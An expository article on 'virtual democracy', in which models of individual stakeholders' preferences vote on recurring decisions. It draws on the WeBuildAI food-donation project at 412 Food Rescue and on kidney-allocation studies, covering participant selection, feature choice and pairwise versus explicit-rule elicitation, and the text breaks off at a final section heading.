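# Letting Models of Stakeholders' Preferences Vote on Algorithmic Decisions

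## How preference models can vote on decisions

Virtual democracy is a method for automating recurring decisions. Its designers collect people's judgments on example cases, build a small statistical model of each person's preferences, and let the models vote on each new case. Kahng, Lee and colleagues named the method in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019), when they were building such a system with a food charity in Pittsburgh.

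### From a phone call to a vote

Suppose a grocery store calls 412 Food Rescue, which passes surplus food on to other non-profit organisations, and offers a carload of bread. Three organisations could use it: a food pantry, a homeless shelter and an after-school programme. (The three are imaginary, but the charity's system uses facts of the same kind.)

Before the call, the researchers recruited *stakeholders*, people or organisations that the decisions affect or that help carry them out. Here these were the businesses that donate food, the organisations that receive it, the volunteers who drive it and the charity's own staff. Each stakeholder answered a series of *pairwise comparisons*, questions about which of two options should be chosen. Kahng and colleagues collected roughly 100 comparisons from each stakeholder. The options were possible recipients, and every question gave the type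 of donation and seven *features* of each recipient. Features are recorded facts that a model may use, such as the travel time from the donor or the poverty rate in the neighbourhood.

The researchers then fitted a *preference model* to each person's answers. This is a formula or program that predicts how that person would rank the options in a new case. The simplest kind is a list of weights, one for each feature. The program multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results, and the recipient with the higher total ranks higher. If a volunteer kept choosing the nearer organisation, their model puts a heavy weight on short journeys.

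When the bread comes in, the program can hold the vote without anyone telephoning the volunteer. It uses each model to rank the options, then combines the rankings with a *voting rule*, a method that turns many people's rankings into one. For the food project, *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) used the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. With three voters, the vote on the bread might go as follows.

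| Recipient | Travel time | Local poverty rate | Weeks since last donation | Volunteer's model | Pantry worker's model | Staff member's model | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food pantry | 10 min | 12% | 4 | 1st | 3rd | 2nd | 3 |
| Shelter | 25 min | 35% | 10 | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 4 |
| After-school programme | 40 min | 50% | 2 | 3rd | 1st | 3rd | 2 |

Each organisation is some model's first choice, and the shelter wins because no model ranks it last. In practice, there are more voters and hundreds of organisations, and some votes count more than others. The program then shows the twelve highest-ranked organisations to a *dispatcher*, the employee who assigns incoming donations, and the dispatcher makes the final choice.

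The result depends heavily on the accuracy of the predictions. If the staff member actually preferred the pantry to the shelter, and the model reversed only that pair, then the true rankings would have given the pantry four points and the shelter three, and the bread would have gone to the pantry. A virtual vote replaces an election that never took place, so it is useful only if both would usually produce the same result.

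### Why let models vote at all

Kahng and colleagues start from an old weakness of voting, which is that people must find the time to cast a vote, and preferably an informed one, whenever a new question arises. A charity that places over a hundred donations in a day cannot ask its donors and drivers to vote on each one. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) describes three circumstances in which people might leave a moral decision to a computer. The decision may have to be made too quickly for any human, as when a self-driving car is about to crash. It may be too minor to bother a person with, although many such decisions together matter a good deal; the paper's example is choosing advertisements online. Or it may be hard to separate from a calculation that exceeds human ability. Placing food donations fits the second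 circumstance, and matching kidney donors to patients, the paper's subject, fits the third.

Online deliberation now faces the same shortage of attention. Thousands of people submit opinions on platforms such as Polis and Remesh, and nobody can review them all, so the platforms increasingly predict the missing votes. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) found that models with comparable accuracy on individual votes can differ substantially in how well they preserve the pattern of agreement and conflict across the group.

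Lack of time explains why a computer should decide, but not why it should consult anybody's preferences. A developer could write down an objective, such as the shortest total driving distance, and have the program optimise for it, but Lee and colleagues argue that any such objective contains value judgments, whether or not anyone has discussed them. Somebody has to decide what "fair" means and how much fairness to give up for shorter drives. Optimisation can't find the right balance, because the optimiser needs that balance as an input. People who fully agree on a principle often disagree when they have to choose a metric or a threshold.

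Developers who make these choices alone can also misjudge a community. Lee and colleagues cite software for scheduling school start times in Boston. Its developers tried to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things that the people affected cared about. The software met local opposition, and the city never adopted it. Kidney exchanges have a less visible version of this problem. According to Freedman and colleagues, a committee typically sets the priorities, often in an opaque and ad hoc way.

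Lee and colleagues accept that where everyone agrees on a single legitimate measure, an organisation can design the algorithm itself and save the considerable resources that participation requires. The case for voting is strongest where the staff themselves do not know how to balance competing aims, as at 412 Food Rescue.

### Where the idea came from, and its near relatives

The proposal appeared early in 2017 in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues on how a machine might make moral decisions across many domains. Among other things, they suggested describing dilemmas by their morally relevant features, gathering human judgments on them and training a program on the results. For cases where people disagree, they mentioned, in a parenthesis, "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote over the relevant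 alternatives". Another possibility was to use only the values that everyone shares.

Conitzer and colleagues also hoped that combining many people's views might produce better moral decisions than any one person makes, because individual mistakes would cancel out. This is plausible for mistakes that differ from person to person, but voting would not remove a prejudice that most of the voters share.

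Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues soon built a working system, which they described in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017, presented at a conference in 2018). It decides what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid a fatal crash. They used about 18 million pairwise comparisons from 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website that presents such dilemmas. A car in an emergency has no time to consult a model of each visitor's preferences, so the system merges the models into one summary model beforehand. The food donation project, which also began in 2017, had few voters and didn't need split-second answers, so Kahng and colleagues could keep every person's model and consult all of them on each donation.

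One alternative to a vote on every case is to merge the individual models. Another is to skip individual models and fit a single model to everyone's pooled answers. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) compares these designs and places Freedman and colleagues' kidney work in the pooled group, together with the usual way of training language models on human feedback. Noothigattu and colleagues had already remarked that the kidney work involves no voting.

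Pooling everyone's answers can hide disagreements that a separate model for each person preserves, even though both methods start from the same pairwise comparisons. Suppose a nearby recipient beats a poorer one in 70 of every 100 answers. Perhaps 30 people in 100 firmly put poverty first, or perhaps all 100 waver and each picks the poorer recipient three times in ten. The pooled answers look the same in both cases. With a model for each person, the 30 dissenters' votes stay separate, so anyone can see how they voted or give their group more or fewer votes. However, Baharav and colleagues point out that a fresh vote on every case may produce decisions that follow no single consistent rule, whereas a fixed formula applies the same openly stated weights every time.

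Virtual democracy also differs from ordinary consultation, and the food charity provides an example of both. Before anyone there built a preference model, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (2017), interviewed 31 people about what a fair distribution of donations would be. They spoke to donors, volunteers, staff of recipient organisations, clients of food pantries and passers-by in cafés, as well as the charity's community manager. A designer can learn a lot from such interviews, but still has to turn the opinions into code and settle the conflicts between them. In *WeBuildAI*, the participants' own models go into the algorithm, which removes one step where a designer could misread opinions or introduce bias. The designers still have plenty of discretion, since they choose whom to invite, which questions to ask and how to count the votes. The organisation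 gives up some control over the result.

### The problem at 412 Food Rescue

412 Food Rescue began work in March 2015. When Lee, Kim and Lizarondo described it two years later, one community manager and an intern matched donations with recipient organisations. When a donor called about leftover food, the manager asked what it was and how much there was, estimated how many households it could feed, and phoned organisations that might want it. Once an organisation accepted, 412 Food Rescue advertised the trip to volunteers. Donations came in at random times, sometimes several at once, and there was little time to find both a recipient with staff on hand and a driver for each one.

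Under this pressure the manager often chose for convenience, sending food to organisations that came to mind or were known to answer the phone. By the time of *WeBuildAI*, the charity had a few dispatchers working each day, and on a busy day each handled over 100 donations. The distribution had become very uneven, with 20% of the recipient organisations receiving 70% of the donations. Lee and colleagues attribute this unplanned imbalance partly to memory, since dispatchers tended to think of the places they had sent food to recently.

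The charity wanted an algorithm to lighten the dispatchers' work and make the distribution more equitable. Lee and colleagues define *equity* as giving food to the recipients who need it more, and they measure *efficiency* by how far a donation has to travel. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so if the algorithm favours short trips, volunteers spend less time driving, but organisations in those areas may receive more of the food. If it favours need, the drives may be longer and the staff may have to work harder to find someone willing to make them. The charity depends on the goodwill of everyone involved, so it could not simply put the burden on one group.

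Equity in this sense differs from an even distribution. The 20% and 70% figures show how concentrated the donations were, but not whether the organisations that received the most food were the needy ones. A charity could spread its food evenly and still send too much of it to well-off neighbourhoods. An algorithm for 412 Food Rescue therefore has to be judged on equity, evenness and distance.

### Two ways of allocating kidneys

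The other body of work concerns kidneys, and it uses the same terms for two quite different procedures. One allocates kidneys from people who have died. For each kidney, a computer screens out the incompatible patients on the waiting list and ranks the rest, producing a list called a match run. In the United States, the ranking depends primarily on waiting time, according to the National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022). The rules of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national transplant network, also direct the kidneys likely to work longest first to the patients likely to need them longest. Children get priority for some of the best kidneys, and patients whose immune systems would reject most organs get priority for kidneys they are likely to tolerate.

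A *kidney exchange* serves patients who have a willing living donor, often a relative, whose kidney they cannot accept. OPTN's *Update Kidney Paired Donation Policy* describes the basic swap, in which the donor in each pair gives to the patient in the other. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a type A patient has a type B donor and a type B patient has a type A donor, so exchanging donors helps both patients. If another pair exactly like the second is added, only one of the two type B patients can take part in the swap, and the medical facts in the example do not determine which.

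In larger swaps, each donor gives to the next patient around a loop. Exchanges usually limit loops to a maximum of two to four pairs, because all the operations must happen at the same time so that no donor can back out once their own patient has received a kidney. Some exchanges also run chains, which start with a donor who has no patient of their own. Finding the best set of loops and chains in a large pool is computationally very hard, and several countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, use optimisation software for it.

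A waiting list thus requires choosing which patient gets a particular kidney, while an exchange requires choosing a whole set of transplants. Survey questions fit the waiting list much more naturally. Freedman and colleagues asked respondents which of two patients should get a single kidney, then applied the answers to an exchange. They used the answers only to break ties between sets with the same number of transplants, because they had not asked respondents to weigh one patient against two.

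The kidney studies are research exercises, not working transplant programmes. Freedman and colleagues surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and tested the resulting priorities in a simulated exchange. They do not advocate applying those priorities to real patients, and write that a real system would need input from patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) is a later qualitative study of how people make such choices. The food project, by contrast, worked with the people its decisions affect, though in 2019 its use in daily operations was still only planned.

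## Choosing the participants and the facts the models may use

Before anyone answers a question, the designers of a virtual vote choose whose preferences to model and which facts about each option the models will see. Only people whose preferences are modeled get a vote, and those votes can depend only on facts recorded as features.

### The 23 participants in WeBuildAI

The staff of 412 Food Rescue emailed the donors, volunteers and recipient organisations on their contact list. Lee and colleagues answered the replies in the order they came in. They asked about each person's organisation and experience with the charity to get a varied mix of participants, and limited each group to five to eight people. They also recruited all three employees who oversee the matching, because they see the whole operation from pick-up to delivery.

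This gave them 23 participants: six donors, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and the three employees. (A couple who took part together are counted as one volunteer.) The recipient organisations ranged from an after-school programme with 20 clients a month to a food pantry with 500, and one was an animal shelter. The researchers paid $10 an hour for four or five sessions spread over a year.

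Lee and colleagues wanted a small group for this first trial so that they could get detailed feedback. They defend relying on people who come forward by pointing out that elections and public forums do the same. But an election invites every eligible voter, while the invitation to this trial went only to people already in touch with the charity.

The method also produced a narrow sample. Everyone was white except one Asian participant, which Lee and colleagues attributed to the makeup of Pittsburgh's volunteers and non-profit staff. Driving for the charity takes a car and free time, which not everyone has. Of the sixteen participants who answered an optional survey about themselves, fourteen had at least a bachelor's degree. The respondents' median household income was $62,500, compared with about $41,000 in the neighbourhoods that receive the food. The researchers planned to seek out minority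 participants in the next round.

Only 15 of the 23 participants completed every session. The other eight dropped out as their jobs or schedules changed. Five of the six volunteers stayed to the end, but only two of the six donors did. All 23 models still vote in the final algorithm, including those of the people who left. Seven of those eight people had spent only one hour on model-building, in which they answered 40 to 50 pairwise comparisons. Unlike the other participants, they never compared their model with their own later judgments.

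### Leaving out the people who eat the food

None of the 23 took part as a client of a food pantry or shelter. Lee and colleagues explain that their questions were about how to run the service, and that clients rarely know where a pantry's food comes from and lack the experience to weigh the effects on donors and drivers. They relied on the staff of recipient organisations to represent clients' interests. They add that, for privacy reasons, the charity had no contact details for clients.

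The team's own earlier interviews provide a test of these reasons. In 2017 Lee, Kim and Lizarondo spoke to five clients of one food pantry, for about 15 minutes each, while they waited their turn. The clients did not know where a donation came from unless it carried the donor's label, and the argument is correct on that point. But they had no trouble comparing allocation methods. All five thought that the neediest should have the best chance of receiving food, and they accepted low-paid work and living in a "food desert", an area with little fresh food for sale, as signs of need. One of them suggested that people vote on which factors should count, which is similar to what the researchers later built.

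Clients may well know too little about the driving, which is a reason to explain it to them, and Lee and colleagues did plan to add an educational component for clients later. They also did not apply the test of experience to everyone. Donors got models even though they have no part in the process once the food leaves their doors, which is why the participants gave them the fewest votes.

Staff can represent clients only if the two groups agree, and in the 2017 interviews they did not quite agree. Most of the staff of recipient organisations also began by favouring the neediest, but when the researchers asked them to rank measures of need, three of the five refused, saying that they could not rank organisations that were all in need. Lee, Kim and Lizarondo conclude that most of the staff and volunteers favoured equal treatment, whereas clients favoured priority for need. They suggest that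 people who meet the hungry face to face find need harder to rank. This can't explain why clients favoured priority for need, since clients are the closest to the problem. Five clients at one pantry are far too few to establish what clients in general think, but their answers give a reason to doubt that staff could speak for them on the question the algorithm had to settle.

Without contact details, the researchers couldn't send an email, but they could have recruited in person. They had done so for the 2017 interviews, when they asked a pantry's director for permission and approached people there. Attending sessions over a year would have been hard for someone with no reliable phone. Attending one would have been much easier, and the researchers needed only one session to build a model for each of seven other participants.

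Other researchers have later questioned similar choices. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) quotes an anonymous researcher from a social welfare project whose team started with the people it could easily contact and left out those it most wanted to benefit. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025), a study of recruitment in 37 AI projects, describes a researcher who left out a group because ethics approval and other formalities might have added years to the work. This researcher came to think that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. Many projects don't disclose whom they left out, but Kim and colleagues list *WeBuildAI* among those that do.

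### Survey workers, patients and professionals

The kidney researchers found participants much more easily. Freedman and colleagues recruited 100 workers on Mechanical Turk to suggest features, and another 289 for the comparisons that followed. The first group ranged in age from 22 to 64, in politics from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, and in education from unfinished high school to a doctorate. Despite this range, the respondents may not be representative, as Freedman and colleagues accept. Respondents also did not need any connection with kidney disease.

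Patients, donors and surgeons know things that survey workers don't. One of the later questions involved a patient with skin cancer in remission, and a layperson can only guess how this affects the patient's survival. Freedman and colleagues write that whoever makes such judgments for a real exchange should be able to consult experts first. But they doubt that medical training helps anyone decide how much it should matter that a patient has small children. A surgeon has no more right to be heard on that question than a patient or a member of the public.

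Patients also have a personal interest in the result. A 65-year-old on the waiting list who says how much age should count is partly deciding their own chances. Survey workers have no such interest, which makes them more impartial but also means that a careless answer does them no harm.

Inviting everyone concerned does not guarantee a balanced group either. Early in 2022 the American transplant network asked the public to compare the factors that might decide who receives a donated pancreas. It put the exercise on its website and presented it at 11 regional meetings and ten committee meetings. According to OPTN (2022), 390 people responded, of whom 63% were professionals at transplant hospitals and 12% were patients. If the network pooled the answers, hospital professionals would outweigh patients by about five to one. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (Larkin, 2022), a parallel report,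 presents the priorities of different demographic groups separately, which at least makes the differences between them visible.

Large online samples can also lack local knowledge. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) raises this problem for crowdsourced moral dilemmas, and cites a finding that Swiss residents' preferences about the ethics of self-driving cars differed from those in other countries. The small Pittsburgh group has an advantage here because its members knew the charity and the city, while respondents in the kidney study were asked to imagine the policy of an unnamed country.

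### Does taking part give people any power?

Some critics think participation of this kind can do harm. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make its decisions look legitimate while keeping control of them. They give the example of cities that require public workshops before approving a building project, where the experts hold the workshops and then ignore what people said.

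Sloane and colleagues divide participation into work, consultation and justice. Participation as work covers everything people do that improves a system, such as labelling images or solving the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, often without pay or even knowing it. Consultation is a short project in which designers ask for opinions. Participation as justice is a long partnership in which the people affected design the system together with the experts. Sloane and colleagues call for consent and fair pay for the work, consultation that fits its setting, and genuine, lasting partnerships.

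By these standards the kidney survey was paid work, but not well paid. Participants received 85 cents for a task that took nine minutes on average, which is less than $6 an hour. *WeBuildAI* did better because it paid more, dealt with one charity's actual problem and kept in touch with most of its participants for a year. It still wasn't a partnership in Sloane and colleagues' sense, since the charity had decided to introduce an algorithm before the participants built any models, and the researchers ran the process.

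Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers on participatory AI and found that project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the projects. Only eight projects gave participants a say in the model, for instance in its features or objective, and only 18 went back to the same people more than once. None let participants rule out the use of AI, partly because the review only included projects that were building AI systems. *WeBuildAI* therefore gave its participants more influence than most projects did.

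Delgado and colleagues nonetheless cite it as an example of an "algorithmic proxy", a model that takes part in place of a person. They have similar doubts about human stand-ins, such as teachers who answer for their pupils. The food project used both, since a model of an employee at an organisation that serves pantry clients represented those clients' interests in the vote.

Several of the researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed said that limited participation is better than none. One admitted that by "participatory" they often meant two hours of someone's time, but thought that getting closer to what people want was still a gain. Delgado and colleagues answer that a token exercise can be worse than nothing if it exploits the participants, strengthens those who already hold power or replaces more serious participation. They ask designers to state at the outset how much authority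 participants will have, but don't insist that participants run every project.

Virtual democracy has a better reply, at least to the complaint that experts can listen politely at a workshop and then do as they planned. Once a person's model is in the program, the program counts its vote on every donation. The dispatcher can still choose another organisation from the list, but nobody can quietly leave the participants' opinions out of the ranking. The designers still control who gets a model and which facts the models may use. Lee and colleagues concede that their method will not by itself give every stakeholder equal power, and indeed the vote included no clients.

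### How the food project chose its eight features

Control over the features matters because people can only express preferences about what the designers show them. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) examines this problem in San Francisco's public schools, where families rank schools and an algorithm assigns the places. It describes the rankings as a coarse and incomplete record of what families need. The district could instead ask families to weight facts about schools, but the paper argues that the community would then have to deliberate about which facts to offer.

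At 412 Food Rescue, the features came from the 2017 interviews. Lee, Kim and Lizarondo showed people handouts describing three ways to allocate a donation: send it to the nearest organisation, draw lots with equal chances, or draw lots with better chances for organisations in greater need. They also supplied a list of facts that might measure need, which people could rank, including an organisation's budget and size, whether its clients belonged to a minority, and whether it was in a poor area or a food desert. The researchers meant the handouts to start a conversation, and interviewees could combine the methods or propose their own, but some of the ideas people "mentioned" had been on the researchers' list.

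For *WeBuildAI*, Lee and colleagues kept the factors that came up most often and for which they had reliable data. Distance came up more than any other factor. The table lists the eight features they used.

| Feature | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | Expected drive from the donor to the recipient | 0 to over 60 minutes |
| Recipient size | Clients served each month | 0 to 1,000 |
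| Food access | Official rating of the client neighbourhood's access to fresh, healthy food | Normal, low or extremely low |
| Income level | Median household income in the client neighbourhood | $0 to over $100,000 |
| Poverty rate | Share of people in the client neighbourhood below the federal poverty line | 0 to 60% |
| Last donation | Weeks since the charity last sent the organisation food | 1 to 12, or never |
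| Total donations | Carloads received in the past three months | 0 to 12 |
| Donation type | Common (bread or produce) or uncommon (such as meat, dairy or prepared food) | About 70% are common |

Both conditions had drawbacks. Counting mentions misses concerns that only a few people raise, even though these may be important. Interviewees also cared about how quickly an organisation can hand out food to its clients, but this did not become a feature.

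Lee and colleagues withheld each organisation's type and address from the models. They feared that a label such as "shelter", or a street in a particular part of town, would suggest the clients' race, sex or age and bring out participants' prejudices or false assumptions. In the example of the carload of bread, the models would have received figures for each organisation but nothing to identify the shelter. As a result, participants who believe, for respectable reasons, that homeless people or children should come first cannot build that priority into their models.

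### What the kidney respondents thought should count

To keep their own opinions out, Freedman and colleagues asked 100 survey workers to name the relevant facts about patients. Each worker read a short description of the kidney waiting list and imagined that a country was writing a new policy for it. They then listed four facts that the policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories and discarded facts that the American system already uses, such as medical compatibility.

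| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health affected by behaviour, such as diet or drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health, such as the outlook for a cancer | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

Freedman and colleagues considered only categories that more people had approved than rejected, which excluded race. They then took the top three, because the numbers fell steeply after the third, general health.

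Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that age's lead is probably due in part to the question, which gave age as an example of the kind of fact a policy might use. They included an example to steer respondents towards specific facts about individuals, and chose age because it had been a common answer in informal trials and was already a factor in American kidney policy. They hoped the distortion would be small, but its size is unknown because they had no comparison group that saw the question without the example.

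Open questions also record only the factors respondents think of, and respondents might approve of others if asked. Freedman and colleagues point out that only nine respondents mentioned a criminal record, but 30 might have said yes if asked directly whether it should count. The same applies to a patient's expected future (life expectancy and quality of life after surgery). Respondents who mentioned it favoured using it by eight to one, the same ratio as for age, but only a tenth as many mentioned it as mentioned age. A second survey that asked every respondent about every category would have distinguished unpopular factors from those respondents had not thought of.

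The researchers then had to turn broad categories into facts that fit in a question. Age became either 30 or 70. Health affected by behaviour became either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and general health became either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Respondents had proposed the categories but did not choose these versions. Someone who thinks drug use should count against a patient might feel differently about drinking.

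### Missing facts and facts that stand in for others

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* warns that if the features used to describe the options are poorly chosen, no method of questioning or voting can recover what people really think.

Sometimes there is no data on a relevant fact. The charity's manager once offered a load of mangoes to a food pantry because she knew that it served refugee families from Southeast Asia. A worker at the pantry gave this to Lee, Kim and Lizarondo as an example of a match that an algorithm would miss. None of the eight features records what a pantry's clients like to eat. A dispatcher who knows this can still choose the pantry if it is among the twelve organisations that the program recommends.

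At other times designers substitute data on something close to the relevant fact. Income, poverty and food access in *WeBuildAI* all describe the neighbourhood, since the charity has no such figures for the clients themselves. One recipient organisation had objected in 2017 that a neighbourhood's income is a poor guide to the needs of people whom rising rents have forced to move. If wealthier households move in around a pantry, the area's median income rises and its poverty rate falls, so the models rank the pantry lower even if the same people still queue there. More participants would not help. An error in one person's model affects only one vote, but all the models use the same neighbourhood figures, so an error in those can push every vote in the same direction.

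A missing fact can also distort what a model learns from honest answers. A respondent who cares only about how many years of life a transplant will add, but is told only the patients' ages, will choose the younger patient every time. Their model then learns to favour youth itself. It will rank a 30-year-old with a poor outlook above an otherwise healthy 55-year-old, even though the respondent would give the kidney to the 55-year-old.

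The hardest case is when a fact that everyone accepts is linked to one that the designers have ruled out. Travel time, for example, can be linked to race even when participants never see an address, as in *WeBuildAI*. In the 2017 interviews, one volunteer, an African American woman in her sixties, objected that sending food to the nearest organisation would push out the Black community, which did not live close to the donors. If the models put enough weight on short journeys, Black neighbourhoods could receive less food even if no participant had thought about race. Weight on poverty might cancel or even reverse this effect. The only way to find out is to keep data on race separate from the models and use it to check where the food goes. When Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm, they compared the poverty, income and food access of the areas it served, but not their racial makeup.

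## Asking for judgments: pairwise comparisons or explicit rules

Once the designers have chosen the features, they need to learn how much each participant thinks every feature should count. They can infer this from pairwise comparisons, such as whether food should go to one pantry or to another that is twenty minutes further away but serves a poorer neighbourhood. They can also ask for an *explicit-rule model*, in which the participant writes the scoring rule by assigning points to each feature. Lee and colleagues had the same people in Pittsburgh do both, so they could see where a person's two models disagreed and which one the person preferred.

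### Three sessions with each participant

In the first session, a web application generated two recipient organisations by drawing a value for each feature at random, and the participant chose which should get the donation. The application left out improbable combinations, such as a very high income with a very high poverty rate. Participants answered 40 to 50 of these questions in an hour while thinking aloud, then gave a short interview. The researchers fitted a *random utility model* (the "trained model") to each person's answers. This statistical model assumes that a person picks the option whose value, plus random noise, is higher.

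The second session also took about an hour. Participants were given a printout of the features and wrote down how many points a recipient should earn for each one. The examples in the instructions ran from 0 to 30 points, but people could use any range. The recipient with the highest total would get the food. Participants then tried their rule on three to five comparisons from the application and adjusted it if they disliked the result. Two wanted more time and came back for another half hour. Lee and colleagues had also tried drawing decision trees by hand, but the trees soon became too convoluted.

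Writing a rule changed some people's minds, which left their trained models out of date. The researchers therefore sent a link to the application to anyone who wanted to update their model, and 13 participants answered another 50 to 100 comparisons.

Before the third session, participants all answered the same 50 new comparisons. A researcher then spent 60 to 90 minutes with each of the 15 remaining participants. Graphs showed how many points each model, labelled only "Model X" or "Model Y", gave for every value of a feature. The researcher worked out on paper how each model had scored the two organisations in every new comparison where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. The participant then chose the model that better represented their thinking, and only afterwards learned which was which.

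### Which model predicted people better

The fresh questions measured each model's *held-out accuracy*, the share of a person's answers that the model predicts correctly on questions not used to fit it. The table shows the results for 14 participants. The fifteenth, an employee of the charity, chose a model but did not finish the questions.

| Participant | Trained model | Explicit rule |
|---|---|---|
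| D2, school dining manager | 86% | 68% |
| D4, grocery store manager | 78% | 68% |
| F2, charity employee | 92% | 68% |
| F3, charity employee | 92% | 86% |
| R1, human services manager | 90% | 80% |
| R2, shelter and pantry director | 90% | 76% |
| R3, food pantry employee | 78% | 70% |
| R5, food pantry worker | 94% | 92% |
| R7, meal delivery manager | 74% | 74% |
| V1, volunteer | 90% | 76% |
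| V3, volunteer | 92% | 82% |
| V4, volunteer couple | 78% | 82% |
| V5, volunteer | 56% | 80% |
| V6, volunteer | 68% | 88% |

The trained models averaged about 83% and the explicit rules about 78%. The trained model did better for ten people, worse for three, and equally well for one. Ten of the 15 participants chose the trained model as the better representation of their views.

Lee and colleagues rightly decline to draw a general conclusion from so few people. The average gap is about two and a half questions out of 50. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as ten to three would happen by chance about one time in eleven.

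The averages also hide how badly a method can fail for one person. V5's trained model predicted 28 of the 50 test answers, barely better than chance. V5 can't have answered at random, because the written rule predicted 40 of the same answers. Either the trained model had learned from answers that V5 would no longer give, or its form did not suit the way V5 thinks. If a designer had used only comparisons, V5's vote would have barely reflected V5's judgments.

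The order of the sessions favoured the trained models. Many participants wrote their rule halfway through the process and built their trained model last, so the model reflected their latest thinking. The model also benefited from the work on the rule, because these participants answered the extra comparisons more consistently after writing down their principles.

The test's format also favoured the trained models, because it consisted of comparisons, the same kind of question they had learned from. If someone's rule expresses an ideal that they depart from when comparing two particular organisations, the test counts every departure against the rule. Accuracy on this test measures how well a model imitates a person's choices, not how well it expresses what the person thinks the policy should be.

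Some participants who chose the trained model liked its finer balance between factors, or preferred its straight lines to the abrupt steps in their own rules. Four of the five who chose their explicit rule said it covered everything that mattered to them and nothing else. Their trained models had picked up patterns they disagreed with, such as giving an organisation more points the larger it was.

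### When a person's cases and principles disagree

The fifth was R2, who directs a centre with a shelter and a food pantry. His trained model predicted 90% of his answers and his own rule only 76%, but he chose the rule. He believed a policy should rest on principles rather than case-by-case decisions, so he wanted to settle on a rule and accept whatever followed from it. He didn't trust his answers to the comparisons or the model built from them.

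This is an odd reason for a blind choice, since R2 was not supposed to know which model came from which method. He may have recognised his rule from the graph, because the written rules often appeared as steps and the trained models as straight lines. If so, other participants could have recognised theirs too, and the choice was less blind than the researchers intended.

R2's view also challenges the usual test of a virtual vote, which is whether it gives the same result as a real election would. In his view, the 12 answers that his rule failed to predict were his own mistakes, and a model that reproduces them is worse for it. But judgments about cases sometimes contain knowledge that a rule leaves out. If R2 departs from his rule in a quarter of all cases, perhaps he forgot something when he wrote it. The accuracy figures can't show which explanation is right. To find out, somebody has to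 go through the 12 cases with him and ask, for each one, whether he would change the answer or the rule.

In the first session, a volunteer identified as V1 sometimes favoured larger organisations and sometimes smaller ones. Assigning points for size required V1 to choose a policy, and V1 concluded that size should not matter. V1 then used the next set of comparisons to check whether this principle held up in different situations. Philosophers call the goal of such adjustment *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which a person's general principles and particular judgments agree because the person has revised both. Lee and colleagues combined the two methods with this idea in mind.

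The two methods led to different policies for F3, one of the charity's employees. The comparisons reminded her of real decisions at work, and she concentrated on day-to-day matters such as travel time. When she wrote her rule, she gave priority to income and poverty. She later said that she had been thinking of ideal matches when writing it. She liked that the rule could push her beyond her operational habits, but she chose the model trained on her comparisons because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

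Her choice affects the charity, whose staff had often sent food wherever was convenient. A model trained on an employee's case-by-case judgments may carry some of that habit into the vote, but her written rule might have sent drivers on trips that nobody would accept. She knew about both risks when she chose, and she could weigh them only because she had both models in front of her.

### Why the form of the question might matter

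Lee and colleagues attribute such cases to the difference between abstract and concrete thinking. In their view, assigning points to features makes people think in general terms and brings out their ideals, while choosing between two organisations makes them picture real places, with the emotions and practical limits involved. Many participants said the comparisons felt emotional for this reason. R3, who works at a food pantry, found writing a rule easier because it took the emotion out of the decision, while V1 called the same task "robotic".

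The researchers connect this account with construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that seem further away in time, space, social terms or likelihood. For example, people think of a wedding next year as a celebration of love, but the day before a wedding they think about what to wear. The evidence for the theory has recently come into doubt. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Distance in time increased abstract thinking by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment, and distance in space by 0.04, compared with 0.55. A published reply, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, attributes the small effects to inattentive participants, faulty translations and weak or confusing manipulations,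 and reports a new study that found an effect of distance in time.

This dispute barely weakens the account of what happened in Pittsburgh, because it is about whether distance makes people think abstractly, and nobody in the food project varied distance. Asking people for points is abstract whether or not the theory is right, and F3 described the change in her own thinking. A bigger weakness is that every participant did the comparisons before the rule. Some may have changed their minds as they learned more about the problem, and would have done so whichever method came second. Starting half the participants with the rule would have separated the effect of learning from the effect of the method.

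Comparisons can change people's minds even without a written rule. Delgado and colleagues interviewed a developer of a system for allocating resources who found that many stakeholders' priorities changed greatly during the process. Someone might start out caring only about getting resources close to home. After seeing comparisons that included poverty and income, the person began to wonder whether these should count too, since they might matter to others. Participants therefore learned something about the problem from the same questions that were used to record their views on it.

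### Disliking both options

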